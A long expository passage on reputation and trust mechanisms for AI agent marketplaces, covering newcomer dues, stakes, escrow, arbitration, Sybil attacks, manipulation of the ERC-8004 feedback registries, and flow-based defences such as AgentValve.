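The players could instead punish the whole group by agreeing that after a single breach, nobody will ever cooperate again. In theory, this threat prevents all cheating without putting newcomers at a disadvantage, but in practice one typing error or one malicious player would end cooperation for everyone. Stopping cooperation for only a few rounds doesn't help in a large group, because somebody makes a mistake in almost every round.

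Friedman and Resnick's alternative is a convention they call paying your dues. A newcomer cooperates with established players, who cheat it some of the time. This makes a new name unattractive enough that nobody takes one to escape punishment for deliberate cheating. If a tenth of the players leave each round, established players have to cheat newcomers in about 58% of their meetings for this to work. The average payoff per round falls from 1 to about 0.95.

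"The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms" proves that no equilibrium does substantially better than one in which established players take something from newcomers, provided the group is large, mistakes keep happening and fewer than 30% of players leave per round. Newcomers must expect to earn less than established players, or players could gain by cheating and returning under a new name. Taking from newcomers creates this difference with the least waste, because established players gain part of what newcomers lose.

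In this equilibrium, the threat of dues deters everyone from cheating deliberately, so the dues fall on honest newcomers and a few established players who made a mistake or lost their names by accident.

Friedman and Resnick point out that a slow start, in which newcomers deal only in small amounts, is a less efficient form of dues than a transfer. When a newcomer translates two manuals at cost, the buyers gain what it gives up. If it had to do six-page trials first while full manuals went untranslated, both sides would lose. But a slow start does limit the buyer's risk, which their model leaves out.

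### Entry fees and names for life

A marketplace could replace the dues with an entry fee and trust newcomers immediately. In the translation example, the fee would have to be at least 5. But a provider that expects only one job won't pay 5 for the chance to earn 4, so the marketplace would lose its occasional providers.

A single fee also affects rich and poor players differently. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, money matters 100 times as much to poor players as to wealthy ones, and players stay for ten rounds on average. A fee would have to exceed 100 to deter the wealthy from cheating, but a poor player can expect to earn at most 10. Returning the fees to the players would reduce the burden, but those who planned a short stay would still lose money, and others might stay longer than they wanted to collect their share.

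Friedman and Resnick prefer names that each person can get only once per community. An intermediary checks who the applicant is before issuing one. Other names remain available, but players distrust anyone who uses them. The applicant can hide the chosen name from the intermediary by a method that Friedman and Resnick compare to sealing a letter in an envelope with carbon paper. The intermediary signs the outside, the signature comes through onto the letter, and the applicant later removes the letter and shows it to others. The intermediary knows that this person has a name but not which one, unless it can guess from when a new name appears.

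The community's size involves a trade-off. If a single name covered every online marketplace, a cheat could not escape a bad record by moving to another, but anyone could connect all the activities of the name's owner. The system works only if people don't lend their identities to others.

For AI agents, the intermediary would have to issue names to principals, because a firm can start a thousand copies of a program in minutes. Governments and companies are working on ways to tie agents to their principals. Biometric Update's *‘Age of agentics’ prompts flurry of tools for governance, accountability* reports that Estonia plans to assign digital identities to AI agents and that China has announced a unified system for managing them. It also describes x401, a protocol from the company Proof that lets an online service ask who authorised an agent's actions. An identity of this kind stops whitewashing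 only if the principal can't easily get another one, for example by setting up a new company for a small fee.

### One large breach after a good record

Dues and entry fees won't stop a provider that can gain enough by cheating once to make up for losing its reputation. Gatta and colleagues model this decision, describing a reputation by two numbers between 0 and 1. The level, F, is how well clients rate the agent on average, and the maturity, M, is how much evidence supports that rating, with recent evidence counting for more. Together they determine v, the volume of business that clients entrust to the agent in each period. An agent with two perfect ratings therefore attracts less business than an agent with 200.

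In each period, the agent can continue honestly or deviate. If it continues, it earns a fee on v and decides how much to spend on quality, which improves its later ratings. If it deviates, it takes a share of v, forfeits its stake and begins the next period with a worse reputation, under its old name or a new one.

Deviating brings more than honest work in the current period if

[θ − f − κS(1 − a)]v − κR > 0.

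| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| θ | Share of v that the agent can take by deviating | 0.8 |
| f | Share of v that it earns as an honest fee | 0.1 |
| κS | Stake it forfeits by deviating, as a share of v | 0.2 |
| a | What an honest agent gives up per unit of stake because the money is locked | 0.05 |
| κR | Fixed cost of re-establishing itself afterwards | 0.1 |

With these illustrative values, the square bracket equals 0.8 − 0.1 − 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.51, so the condition holds when v is above 0.1/0.51, or about 0.196. The condition omits the agent's cost of honest work, so an agent with a slightly smaller volume might also gain at once. If v can't exceed 1, a stake of about 63% of v would be enough to make the condition fail at every volume.

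This comparison ignores the future business that an agent loses by deviating. Gatta and colleagues' full model adds up all later profits, discounted by a factor of β per period. They prove that an agent's total expected profit never falls when its rating or maturity rises. But the temptation to deviate, defined as the total profit from deviating minus the total profit from continuing, can rise or fall as reputation improves.

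They get the clearest answer for reputations that change very slowly. Temptation then rises with reputation if

θ − κS > (f − aκS)/(1 − β).

The left side, 0.6 in the example, is what the agent keeps if it steals one unit of business. The right side is what it would earn by handling that unit honestly in every period from now on. An agent with β = 0.95 values this honest income at 0.09/0.05 = 1.8, so a better reputation makes it less tempted to steal. At β = 0.8, the honest income is worth only 0.45, so a better reputation makes the agent more tempted.

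The table compares total profits for the agent with β = 0.8, assuming that after deviating it would restart with a volume of 0.01 and its reputation would hardly recover.

| v | Immediate gain from deviating | Total profit if it stays honest | Total profit if it deviates now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.05 | 0.05 | −0.04 |
| 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| 0.6 | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| 0.8 | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
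| 1.0 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

At volumes between 0.196 and about 0.64, this agent would gain by deviating if it cared only about the current period, but the prospect of future business keeps it honest. Above about 0.64, it gains by deviating even in the long run. It can then deviate after years of honesty, without any change in its preferences, because its good record led clients to entrust it with more.

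A marketplace could prevent this by limiting the agent's volume to 0.6, but clients with larger jobs would then have to split them. It could also raise the fee. In this example, a fee above 0.13 would make honesty the better choice at every volume, but clients would pay more.

Gatta and colleagues also solved the full model numerically. The formula for slow-moving reputations was nearly exact when a reputation moved 0.1% of the way from its old value to the new evidence each period. The formula became less accurate as that percentage rose towards 20%, and temptation could then rise in one range of reputations and fall in another.

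An agent with a long record may lose little from a breach if clients only add one bad rating to it. The same study found that, for a given value of future business, an agent is more tempted to commit a breach if it can keep part of its old reputation than if it has to start again as a newcomer. In the simulations, a forced restart generally reduced the range of reputations at which a breach was the best choice. A marketplace should therefore withdraw the whole record after a proven fraud, but be more lenient after an ordinary failure, since even honest providers sometimes have software faults.

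These results come from a model, not market data. In the model, ratings match quality exactly, with no luck or dishonest reviewers, and an agent that deviates always loses its stake. If only half of all breaches were detected, a stake of 0.2 would deter an agent about as much as a certain loss of 0.1.

### A different agent under the same name

A firm may change its agent for good reasons, such as to use a cheaper or better model, but the effect on the work can be hard to predict. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), Goyal and Ray replaced an agent's model but kept its stored memory. Memories in a fixed format carried over reliably. When the agent had stored compressed notes in ordinary language, its accuracy shifted by 9 to 13 percentage points, depending on which model replaced which.

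A fall of that size can take a long time to show up in a score. Suppose a translation agent has kept 70 promises and broken 30, which gives it a beta score of 0.70. Its firm then changes the model, and the agent starts keeping only 57% of its promises. Without a forgetting factor, the score takes an average of about 130 more jobs to fall below the buyers' threshold of 0.625. Buyers lose 0.88 per job in the meantime, or about 115 in total.

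An agent can also change without anyone intending it. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) reconstructs a failure in an agent called Paul, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5. The software around the model supplied Paul's persona and instructions when a session started but not when it resumed, so from the second turn on, the model had the conversation history but not the persona or instructions. Checking Paul's name, model version or past messages would not have revealed the problem.

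Researchers disagree about what makes an agent the same one over time. *Agent Identity Evals* (2025) defines agentic identity as the attributes that stay constant or nearly so, and proposes measuring properties such as consistency and recovery. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) bases identity on an agent's stored identity, memory and code, so the agent remains the same one when its model changes. This second view helps decide who still owes a client a refund. It doesn't help a buyer who wants to know whether the agent's German will be as good as it was last month, because the paper accepts that the model shapes what the agent can do.

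That buyer needs a new test. The firm could repeat the seven-job test for the product manual, but at 6 for each translation and 2 for each review, this would cost 56, as much as its profit on 14 honest jobs. An agent that keeps 90% of its promises would also fail at least one of the seven jobs, and therefore the test, more than half the time. A longer test could allow for a few failures, but it would cost more. Firms therefore have a reason to keep quiet about changes they consider minor. A marketplace could pay for the tests itself and place some test orders without warning. Those orders should include long jobs that the agent has to interrupt and resume, because a test of single turns only would have missed Paul's fault.

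A change of owner raises a different problem. The new owner may care less about quality, yet buyers will see the old owner's record. Friedman and Resnick cite a 1999 model by the economist Steven Tadelis in which skilled sellers pass their names on to less skilled ones, which makes a good name less informative, though not worthless. But in a later model, Tadelis found that the chance to sell a name privately can keep a seller honest until it leaves. For example, a translation firm that plans to close in December would have no reason to do its last jobs well if it couldn't sell its name.

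If a marketplace wiped the record whenever a name was sold, the name would be worth nothing to a new owner, so the firm would lose the chance to sell it as a reason to keep a good record. If the marketplace hid the sale, customers would trust the new owner because of the old owner's record. The marketplace could instead disclose the sale, keep the old record visible and require a larger deposit from the new owner until it has a record of its own. The name would still have some value, though less than in a secret sale.

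### Stakes, escrow and legal recourse

Each remedy works against some of these problems and imposes its own cost on honest agents.

| Remedy | Where it helps most | Cost to honest agents |
|---|---|---|
| Low pay for newcomers | Whitewashing | Little or no profit on early jobs |
| Entry fee | Whitewashing | Occasional and poorer providers stay away |
| Name tied to a principal | Whitewashing, and finding someone to sue | Less privacy |
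| Stake | One large breach | Locked money |
| Escrow | Non-delivery and visible faults | Later payment and the cost of a review |
| Legal recourse | Losses larger than the fee | Legal costs and delay |
| Re-testing | A changed model or changed instructions | Test costs and slower updates |

A stake has to grow with the provider's unfinished work, since a provider can cheat on several paid orders at once. The marketplace could require a deposit of 5 for every manual in progress and release each deposit when that manual is approved.

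The locked money has a cost even if nobody cheats. With the illustrative values above, a stake of 20% costs an honest agent 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01 per unit of business, a tenth of its fee. Gatta and colleagues prove that, for agents that stay honest, a higher stake never increases spending on quality and may reduce it, because it makes extra business less profitable. Such agents also spend no more on quality as their ratings rise, and no less as their records get longer. A marketplace that sets the stake far above the level needed to deter fraud may get worse translations from its honest providers.

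A larger stake could even increase an established agent's temptation to deviate if the locked money could earn a high enough return elsewhere. In the slow-moving case, this never made an agent that preferred honesty prefer deviation, as long as honest work remained profitable. Gatta and colleagues suggest paying interest on stakes or accepting assets with few other uses. But such assets may also be hard to sell, which matters if the deposit is meant to compensate the victim.

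Escrow uses the client's payment instead of the provider's savings, so a newcomer without money can still take part. *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard for escrow on the Ethereum blockchain. The client deposits the fee, the provider submits its work, and an evaluator approves or rejects it. Only the evaluator can mark the job as completed, and if the job expires first, the client gets a refund. The evaluator can also attach a reason that a reputation system could use.

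Escrow doesn't help with faults that appear after the evaluator has released the money, and it can't cover more than the amount it holds. If a hidden error in a safety manual causes 30 in damages, a refund of 10 leaves the exporter with most of the loss. Friedman and Resnick add that escrow has significant transaction costs, and that insurance, another option, gives the insured party less reason to be careful.

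For larger losses, the exporter may have to go to court or arbitration, where it must prove what the two agents agreed. In June 2026, the American Arbitration Association, which runs a large dispute-resolution service, and the company Integra Ledger launched the Legal Context Protocol to help parties prove such agreements. According to the association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol*, an agent retrieves the terms before it commits and checks them against a short code computed from their text. The payment record includes the code, and each side keeps a copy of the terms. In a later dispute, either side can show what the terms were by recomputing the code from its copy and comparing it with the one in the payment record. The parties can also choose which country's law applies and how to settle disputes.

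A preview of the Legal Context Protocol describes four levels of use. At the lowest level, an agent only finds the terms on the seller's website. The next three levels add, in order, the code, a signature from the party accepting the terms, and connections to escrow and dispute services. The code is probably enough for a fee of 10, while a contract for safety manuals would justify signatures.

The American Arbitration Association acknowledges that the protocol doesn't make an agreement enforceable. An exporter with perfect proof of the terms still gets nothing if it can't find the translation firm or if the firm has no assets. Legal recourse therefore depends on agents' names being tied to their principals and, for small jobs, on cheap proceedings.

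### Who decides that a breach occurred?

Everyone pays an entry fee, so no one has to judge whether it is owed. Friedman and Resnick see this as its advantage over a deposit, which the provider forfeits only if some authority finds that it broke the rules. Software can check whether a provider kept a promise about delivery time, but if the provider promised an accurate translation, someone has to read it, and that reader can be wrong or dishonest.

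Suppose the evaluator rejects a good translation with probability e and accepts a worthless one with probability w. With a deposit of S, an honest provider earns 4 − eS on average and a dishonest one earns 9 − (1 − w)S. Honesty pays if

S(1 − e − w) ≥ 5.

| Good work rejected (e) | Worthless work accepted (w) | Smallest deposit that works | Honest provider's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 5 | 4 |
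| 5% | 5% | 5.6 | 3.7 |
| 10% | 30% | 8.3 | 3.2 |
| 20% | 40% | 12.5 | 1.5 |
| 30% | 40% | 16.7 | −1 |

A marketplace can make up for a mediocre evaluator by requiring a larger deposit, but honest providers then lose more to wrong verdicts. In the last row, they would lose money overall and leave. If the evaluator decides at random, no deposit deters cheating.

A buyer that keeps the deposit shouldn't be the evaluator, because it would gain by rejecting good work. The provider has the opposite interest. In a forum discussion of *ERC-8183*, one participant proposed that evaluators put up stakes and be assigned to jobs partly at random, so that a buyer can't choose a friendly one. A new evaluator would also have to wait before judging its first job, which would make it harder to create many fake evaluators. An evaluator would lose its stake for bad judgments, and the stake would have to exceed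 what it could gain from a bribe.

But someone must then decide which judgments were bad. A second evaluator could review the first, at further cost, and the parties might dispute that verdict too. The translation agent and the exporter can avoid endless appeals by naming a final authority, such as an arbitrator, in their agreed terms before payment.

Human arbitration would usually cost far more than a fee of 10. In 2025 the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator supervised by a human one, according to Law360's *The AI Arbitrator* (2025). It handled only two-party construction disputes that could be settled from documents. A translation dispute might fit the same format, since the original, the translation and the agreed terms are all documents. The arbitrator would still need to know German well enough to tell an awkward sentence from a dangerous one.

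## Detecting false, missing and biased feedback

Few jobs reach an arbitrator, so a provider's score usually depends on what its clients report. Suppose a translation agent with no record asks a friendly firm to report a good job that never happened. Under the beta formula, this one report raises the agent's score from 0.5 to 0.667, above the buyer's threshold of 0.625, so the buyer hires it.

False complaints work the same way in reverse, and a rival translator may profit from them.

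| True record | False reports | Score before | Score after | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No jobs | 1 of praise | 0.5 | 0.667 | Buyers hire it for product manuals |
| No jobs | 6 of praise | 0.5 | 0.875 | Buyers hire it for safety manuals |
| 1 kept, 3 broken | 5 of praise | 0.333 | 0.636 | A bad provider gets work again |
| 1 kept, 0 broken | 1 complaint | 0.667 | 0.5 | A promising newcomer gets no second job |
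| 9 kept, 1 broken | 5 complaints | 0.833 | 0.588 | A good provider loses its clients |

A long record offers some protection, because a rival would need 44 false complaints to bring down a provider that had kept 90 promises and broken 10. But if complaints are free and easy to file, filing 44 is hardly more trouble than filing five.

Jøsang and Ismail's rule for discounting witnesses would stop the simplest of these attacks, because it gives no weight to reports from strangers. But the buyer would also ignore every honest stranger, and on a large marketplace most reports come from strangers.

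### Silence and retaliation

A record can mislead even if every report in it is true. Suppose a provider keeps 60% of its promises. Satisfied clients leave a report 80% of the time and dissatisfied ones 40%. Out of 100 jobs, the provider collects 48 reports of kept promises and 16 of broken ones, so its score approaches 0.75. A buyer who relies on this score expects to gain 2 per job but loses 0.4 on average.

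Collecting more reports doesn't help, because the missing ones are still mostly complaints. If a marketplace published the number of completed jobs, buyers would see that 36 clients said nothing, but they would still have to guess why. Counting every silent client as dissatisfied would give the provider a score of about 0.48, which is too low. Paying a random sample of the silent clients to answer would be better.

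Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser found signs of this problem in a 2002 study of eBay transactions from 1999. More than 99% of buyers' feedback was positive, which they considered too good to believe. Buyers' and sellers' ratings of each other were also strongly correlated. At the time, each side could see the other's rating as soon as it appeared and before leaving its own, so a buyer who complained risked a complaint in return. The correlation could also arise without retaliation, since a deal that goes wrong may annoy both sides. But a buyer gains little by warning strangers, so even a small risk of retaliation is a reason to keep quiet.

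When nearly every rating is positive, buyers can hardly tell good sellers from mediocre ones. Researchers call this rating inflation.

Gary Bolton, Ben Greiner and Axel Ockenfels tested two remedies in *Engineering Trust* (2013). The first was simultaneous disclosure, in which neither side sees the other's rating until both have rated or the deadline has passed. The second added a rating that only buyers could give, similar to the anonymous detailed ratings that eBay introduced in 2007. In their laboratory markets, buyers paid a seller, who then chose what quality to deliver. Both remedies made feedback more informative and trade more efficient. In 2008, eBay went further and stopped sellers from leaving negative ratings for buyers.

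Simultaneous disclosure means traders no longer have to stay silent for fear of a retaliatory rating. But it also discourages some traders from leaving praise in the hope of getting praise back, because the other side can't see their rating before writing its own. A provider can still retaliate later by refusing a client who is known to complain. Simultaneous disclosure also makes no difference if the client and the provider are secretly the same party.

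### One party with many names

An agent that invents reports needs identities to submit them under. In a Sybil attack, one party uses many identities that appear independent. The term comes from *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002), which examines how a computer on a network could tell whether two unfamiliar identities belong to different parties.

If no trusted authority can confirm this, the computer can test each stranger itself. For example, it could set a puzzle that takes an ordinary computer a full minute to solve. An attacker with the computing power of 50 ordinary computers can still pass as 50 agents. If the tests take place at different times, a single computer can pass as any number of agents by solving one puzzle after another.

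The computer could instead accept anyone whom three accepted members vouch for. But an attacker that gets three of its own identities accepted can then use them to vouch for as many others as it likes. Even an attacker with one ordinary computer can exploit the rule if members test newcomers at different times. Among 1,000 honest members, it can present a new identity to each separate group of three and get 333 identities accepted.

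Douceur concludes that without a central authority, Sybil attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions, such as all members having nearly equal resources and testing every newcomer at the same moment. He also warns that some systems rely on an authority without their designers noticing. For instance, a network that allows one member per internet address depends on the organisations that hand out addresses.

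Relying on an authority to certify identities is also difficult. According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, Douceur gives no method for ensuring that each party gets only one certificate. In practice, someone has to check in person or by hand, which is expensive, and the authority also has to find and revoke lost or stolen identities. A marketplace for AI agents may therefore have to accept that some members are Sybils and try to limit what they can achieve.

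### Why a cheat can copy a good reputation

Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, studied whether a scoring rule could prevent agents from benefiting from extra identities, called Sybils. They modelled a reputation system as a network in which agents are points and ratings are links. A rule is symmetric if scores depend only on the pattern of links. Jonathan Traupman explains this as meaning that relabelling the agents changes nothing. Cheng and Friedman proved that no symmetric rule can resist Sybils.

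The three translation agents from the EigenTrust example show why. C had the lowest score, at 0.263, and A the highest, at 0.421. Suppose C creates three new identities, A′, B′ and C′, which rate one another exactly as A, B and C do. The copies and the originals have the same pattern of links, so a symmetric rule must give A′ and A the same score. If all six start with equal scores, A and A′ each end up with 0.21. A buyer who picks an agent with the highest score now has an even chance of hiring C under the name A′. If C made nine copies of the network, it would control nine of the ten highest-ranked agents.

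EigenTrust's designers can break the symmetry by reserving some trust for agents they consider reliable. The copied network then scores zero, because no trust enters it. But C can still score well with a simpler trick. Suppose the designers reserve 20% of the trust for A. C creates one Sybil, gives it all of C's trust, and has the Sybil give all of its trust back to C.

| | A | B | C | C's Sybil |
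|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest ratings | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.22 | – |
| After C adds a Sybil | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.26 |

C goes from last place to first without doing any extra jobs. Trust that reaches C now circulates between C and its Sybil, so less of it returns to A and B. The rule therefore needs both a trusted starting point and a way to stop agents from multiplying the trust they receive.

### Measuring trust as a flow

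Cheng and Friedman showed that some rules based on the flow of trust from a starting point meet this condition. In such a rule, each link can carry a limited amount of trust, and a provider's score is the most trust that can flow to it from the buyer.

Suppose the exporter trusts two other clients, F and G, who have both dealt with M, a cheat. M owns a provider, P, and controls 1,000 Sybils that all praise P.

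| Link | Most trust it can carry |
|---|---|
| Exporter to F | 30 |
| Exporter to G | 20 |
| F to an honest translator | 25 |
| F to M | 5 |
| G to M | 10 |
| M to each of its Sybils | 1,000 |
| Each Sybil to P | 1,000 |

Trust can reach M and its Sybils only through the links from F and G, which carry 5 and 10. P's score is therefore at most 15, however many Sybils M creates and however highly they rate one another. Mathematicians call such a set of links a cut, because removing them would split the network in two. If the exporter never pays P more than 15 before delivery, P can get one order for 10 but not two at once.

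M can raise the limit only by persuading honest agents to trust it more. If M does good work for G, and G raises its link from 10 to 20, P's score rises to 25. The same limit applies to collusion between separate firms, since the calculation doesn't depend on whether M's supporters are one party or many.

A flow-based rule produces no single public ranking, because the exporter's view of P may differ from another buyer's. An honest newcomer also scores zero until an agent that others trust extends some trust to it. If P's score stays at 15 after P cheats the exporter, M can cheat again through another Sybil. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) found in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* that some reputation mechanisms still leave attackers a large benefit, and they proposed stricter requirements than Cheng and Friedman's.

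Somebody also has to choose the starting point. The exporter can use its own past dealings, but a buyer with no past dealings must rely on someone else's, which reintroduces a kind of authority. *MeritRank* (Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse, 2022) describes a trade-off between resisting Sybils, doing without trusted parties and working for many kinds of network.

### What ERC-8004 records

The ERC-8004 registries show what happens when anyone can register and rate. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), in *ERC-8004*, proposed them as a way for agents from different organisations to find and assess one another. There are three:

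- **The identity registry** gives each agent a number and links it to a file describing its services. The owner can transfer the identity to someone else.
- **The reputation registry** stores feedback. A client posts a number with up to two labels, such as "uptime", and can link to a file with more detail, including proof of payment.
- **The validation registry** is for independent checks. The agent's owner asks a named validator to examine a piece of work, and the validator posts a result.

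Ethereum's *ERC-8004* standard doesn't handle payments, define how to turn feedback into a score, or set penalties for careless validators. According to an early draft, it can prove that a registration file belongs to an agent but not that the agent's advertised services work.

In early drafts of *ERC-8004*, a client could rate a provider only if the provider had authorised it to do so when accepting the task. This kept out rivals who had never been clients, but a provider could authorise its own Sybils and refuse a client who seemed hard to please. One participant in the forum discussion objected that the rule inhibited feedback without solving the Sybil problem. The version that went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026 lets anyone rate an agent except its owner and the operators the owner has approved, so a provider can no longer block ratings from dissatisfied clients or from rivals.

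The standard warns that Sybils can distort an unfiltered average of an agent's feedback, and its averaging function requires the caller to list the reviewers whose feedback should count. Its designers expected other organisations to build systems that rate the reviewers.

### What the registries contained in May 2026

Xiong and colleagues collected every entry in the identity and reputation registries on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. They found no working validation registry on any of the three blockchains.

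| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Records with no proof of payment or link to a task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as possibly coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Feedback from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after removing it | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
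| Typical cost of lifting an agent's average to 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Proof of payment is optional, so a review without it isn't necessarily false. Xiong and colleagues therefore also checked whether reviewers on Base had ever sent a payment of the kind x402 usually relies on. Only 6.2% had, and they gave 5.1% of the feedback. Some of the others may have used free services or paid in another way, but a buyer can't tell them from reviewers who never dealt with the agent.

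Some records contain general praise rather than an assessment of the agent's work. QuickNode's *Feedback #1* (2026) shows an Ethereum entry from 30 January that gives agent 14645 a score of 80 with the comment "The way they've standardized agent interactions is going to change the industry." About half an hour later, the same agent received an 84 and another general compliment. Neither file mentions a task or a payment.

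Xiong and colleagues looked for coordinated reviewers by tracing where each one got its first money. A new blockchain account usually needs some cryptocurrency for transaction fees, and the researchers flagged reviewers as a group if the same account had first funded them, directly or through other accounts. Shared funding is a reasonable clue but not proof, since an employer or an exchange may fund many independent people. The method can also miss an attacker who funds each Sybil from a different source. Behaviour in the largest flagged groups does support the suspicion of coordination, since their reviewers worked through long lists of agents, repeating the same scores and labels. One reviewer on Base rated a single agent 1,181 times.

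Coordinated feedback raised some scores and lowered others. Among agents that also had feedback from other reviewers, removing the flagged records typically lowered scores by 11 points on Ethereum but raised them by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. Xiong and colleagues did not establish why the two chains differed, or whether anyone lost money because of a manipulated score.

### How little it costs to move an average

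Because the registry accepts almost any number as a rating, a single extreme one can move an agent's average anywhere. The agent with the most feedback had 1,552 records and an average of 99.9. One rating of about −155,000 would have brought that average to zero.

Limiting ratings to a range from 0 to 100 would prevent this but not ordinary ballot-stuffing. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, the number of perfect scores it needs to reach a target τ is

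n(τ − m)/(100 − τ), rounded up.

An agent with four ratings that average 80 needs 4 × 10/10 = 4 perfect scores to reach an average of 90. Most agents had so few ratings that the median agent on each blockchain needed only one perfect score, so the costs in the table are fractions of a cent or a few cents.

Xiong and colleagues compare the cost of moving a score on Base, $0.0027 per rating, with the payments that agents there had received. The median was $0.70, or 259 times that cost. Past income is only a rough guide to what an attacker could steal, but at that cost an attack would be profitable even if it brought in one cent.

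One recommendation is to use the median rating instead of the average, because an attacker then has to control about half of the ratings. This protects an agent with 1,552 honest ratings much better than one with two. An attacker could outnumber two honest reviewers on Base for about a cent. A robust formula such as the median therefore helps only if the marketplace also limits how much one party can contribute to the score under different names.

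### Testing the standard's own defences

All these figures concern averages that the standard tells buyers not to rely on. Xiong and colleagues therefore examined its three recommended defences.

The first is to count only selected reviewers. A buyer that already knows ten honest reviewers can exclude every Sybil this way. But agents on Ethereum averaged two ratings each, so those ten will rarely have rated the provider it is considering. Systems meant to help buyers choose reviewers did not yet exist. Selecting reviewers also means they must be identifiable, which *Anonymous Credentials for Trustless Agents (ACTA)* treats as a threat to privacy. A client's reviews could show competitors which services it buys.

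The second defence is to average only feedback with the same label. This separates response times from ratings, but reviewers don't use the labels consistently. Some used "review" for scores out of 5 and others for scores out of 100, so an agent with a 4 out of 5 and a 90 out of 100 would get an average of 47. Xiong and colleagues recommend a registry that fixes a unit and range for each label.

The third is to leave scoring to outside services, which can use any method. QuickNode, for instance, combines feedback, validation, Sybil resistance and reliability into one number, and acknowledges that another service could reach a different number from the same data. Such a service can discard suspicious records, but it can't recover reviews that honest clients never wrote. CryptoSlate warns that whoever runs the best filters could become a gatekeeper. Buyers would then still depend on a central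 authority, as one would expect from Douceur's argument, though they could choose between several.

The registries therefore work as a public store of claims. Xiong and colleagues are right that the claims were no basis for trusting a stranger in May 2026, but this was mainly because safeguards around the standard were missing. A marketplace that verified its clients could use the same registries and get much better data.

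### Accepting feedback only for paid work

Xiong and colleagues recommend that each report refer to a payment or task that others can verify. This works better against false complaints than against false praise. To complain about a competitor, a provider would have to buy a translation from it for 10, and the competitor would keep the money. The five false complaints needed to bring down a provider that has kept nine promises and broken one would cost 50.

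A provider that hires and praises itself through a client account it controls loses only the marketplace's commission. Suppose a newcomer uses such an account to pay itself 10 for a translation that nobody needs. If the commission is 5%, the fake job costs 0.5 and raises the newcomer's score to 0.667. The newcomer can then cheat a real buyer and earn 9 before commission. Even a commission of 40% wouldn't stop it, because it would pay 8 in commission on the two jobs and still make a profit of 1, while an honest provider would have no profit left.

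The marketplace could count only one report from each group of accounts with a common source of money, as Xiong and colleagues also suggest. Attackers would respond by funding their accounts separately, which takes more effort. Giving larger payments more weight makes fake praise more expensive, but it also gives wealthy clients more influence. Even when a payment is genuine, the client's report may be inaccurate, and a disappointed client may not write one.

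Another participant in the ERC-8004 forum discussion proposed that anyone reporting misconduct put down a small deposit, and that others have a period to challenge the report. This would discourage frivolous complaints. But an honest client gains nothing by complaining, so even a small chance of losing the deposit would give it a reason to stay silent. The marketplace could offset this by paying a reward for complaints that prove justified.

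### Having someone check the work

An independent validator examines the translation itself, so praise from 1,000 Sybils makes no difference. However, the quality of the evidence depends on which jobs are checked and who checks them. Under the drafts of ERC-8004, the agent's owner requests each check and names the validator, so a provider could submit its best three translations out of 100 to a validator it controls. Buyers should therefore choose the validator themselves or accept only results from checks that the marketplace ordered at random.

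The standard lets a validator check a job by repeating it and comparing results, or by verifying a cryptographic proof that a particular model produced the output. It also allows trusted hardware to certify which program ran. One developer claims in the forum discussion to have built a system in which anyone can dispute a computation. In this system, the two sides narrow their disagreement to a single step, and whoever is wrong forfeits a deposit. The narrowing takes 11 rounds for a computation of four billion steps.

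This suits calculations with one right answer. A language model may translate the same sentence differently on each run, so a different result doesn't prove that the provider cheated. Proof that the promised model ran would expose a firm that had secretly switched to a cheaper one, but it wouldn't show that the German was accurate. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about blockchains, which can preserve a record of what an agent did but can't establish that its reasoning was correct. Somebody still has to read the translation, and when a check costs 2 on a job worth 10, buyers won't have every manual checked.

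### AgentValve

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) limits how much buyers can lose when the evidence is false, whereas the other defences try to improve the evidence. Its protocol measures trust as a flow over links denominated in money, and uses up trust when a provider cheats.

In the earlier network, the links from F and G could carry 15 to M and its Sybils. When the exporter pays P 10 in advance, AgentValve reserves 10 of that capacity, so other buyers who depend on those links can have only 5 at risk at the same time. If the exporter reports that the work was good or acceptable, AgentValve releases the 10. If it reports that the work was bad, AgentValve removes the 10 permanently, and M can't use it again under another name. Honest buyers can therefore lose at most 15 in total through these links. The software that enforces the limit runs on a blockchain, so two buyers can't reserve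 the same capacity.

Malicious buyers could exploit this by filing false complaints to destroy trust between honest agents. To limit the damage, AgentValve gives a buyer a link into the honest part of the network only after the buyer pays an honest provider and reports that the work was good. It also requires payments to follow short paths. If paths are limited to four links, an attacker that has paid honest providers 100 can destroy at most 300 in trust between honest agents. Those payments also buy real services, so the attack may be cheap for an attacker who needs translations anyway.

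Zhang and colleagues tested a prototype on a network built from 2026 Ethereum transactions. With up to 10,000 Sybils, losses stayed within the limit. Because the limit is a mathematical result, this mostly confirms that the software implements it correctly. The number of honest payments AgentValve would block matters more in practice, and it depends on how densely real agents are connected. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* found that agents rarely rate one another and that the feedback network is sparse. In such a network, many honest providers would have no path to a given buyer.

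Newcomers can get a first link by paying a fee to a trust root, one of several agents that the designers assume to be honest. Everyone else's protection depends on these trust roots and on how carefully clients extend trust. AgentValve also gives no warning before a provider with a long honest record cheats, though it limits the loss.

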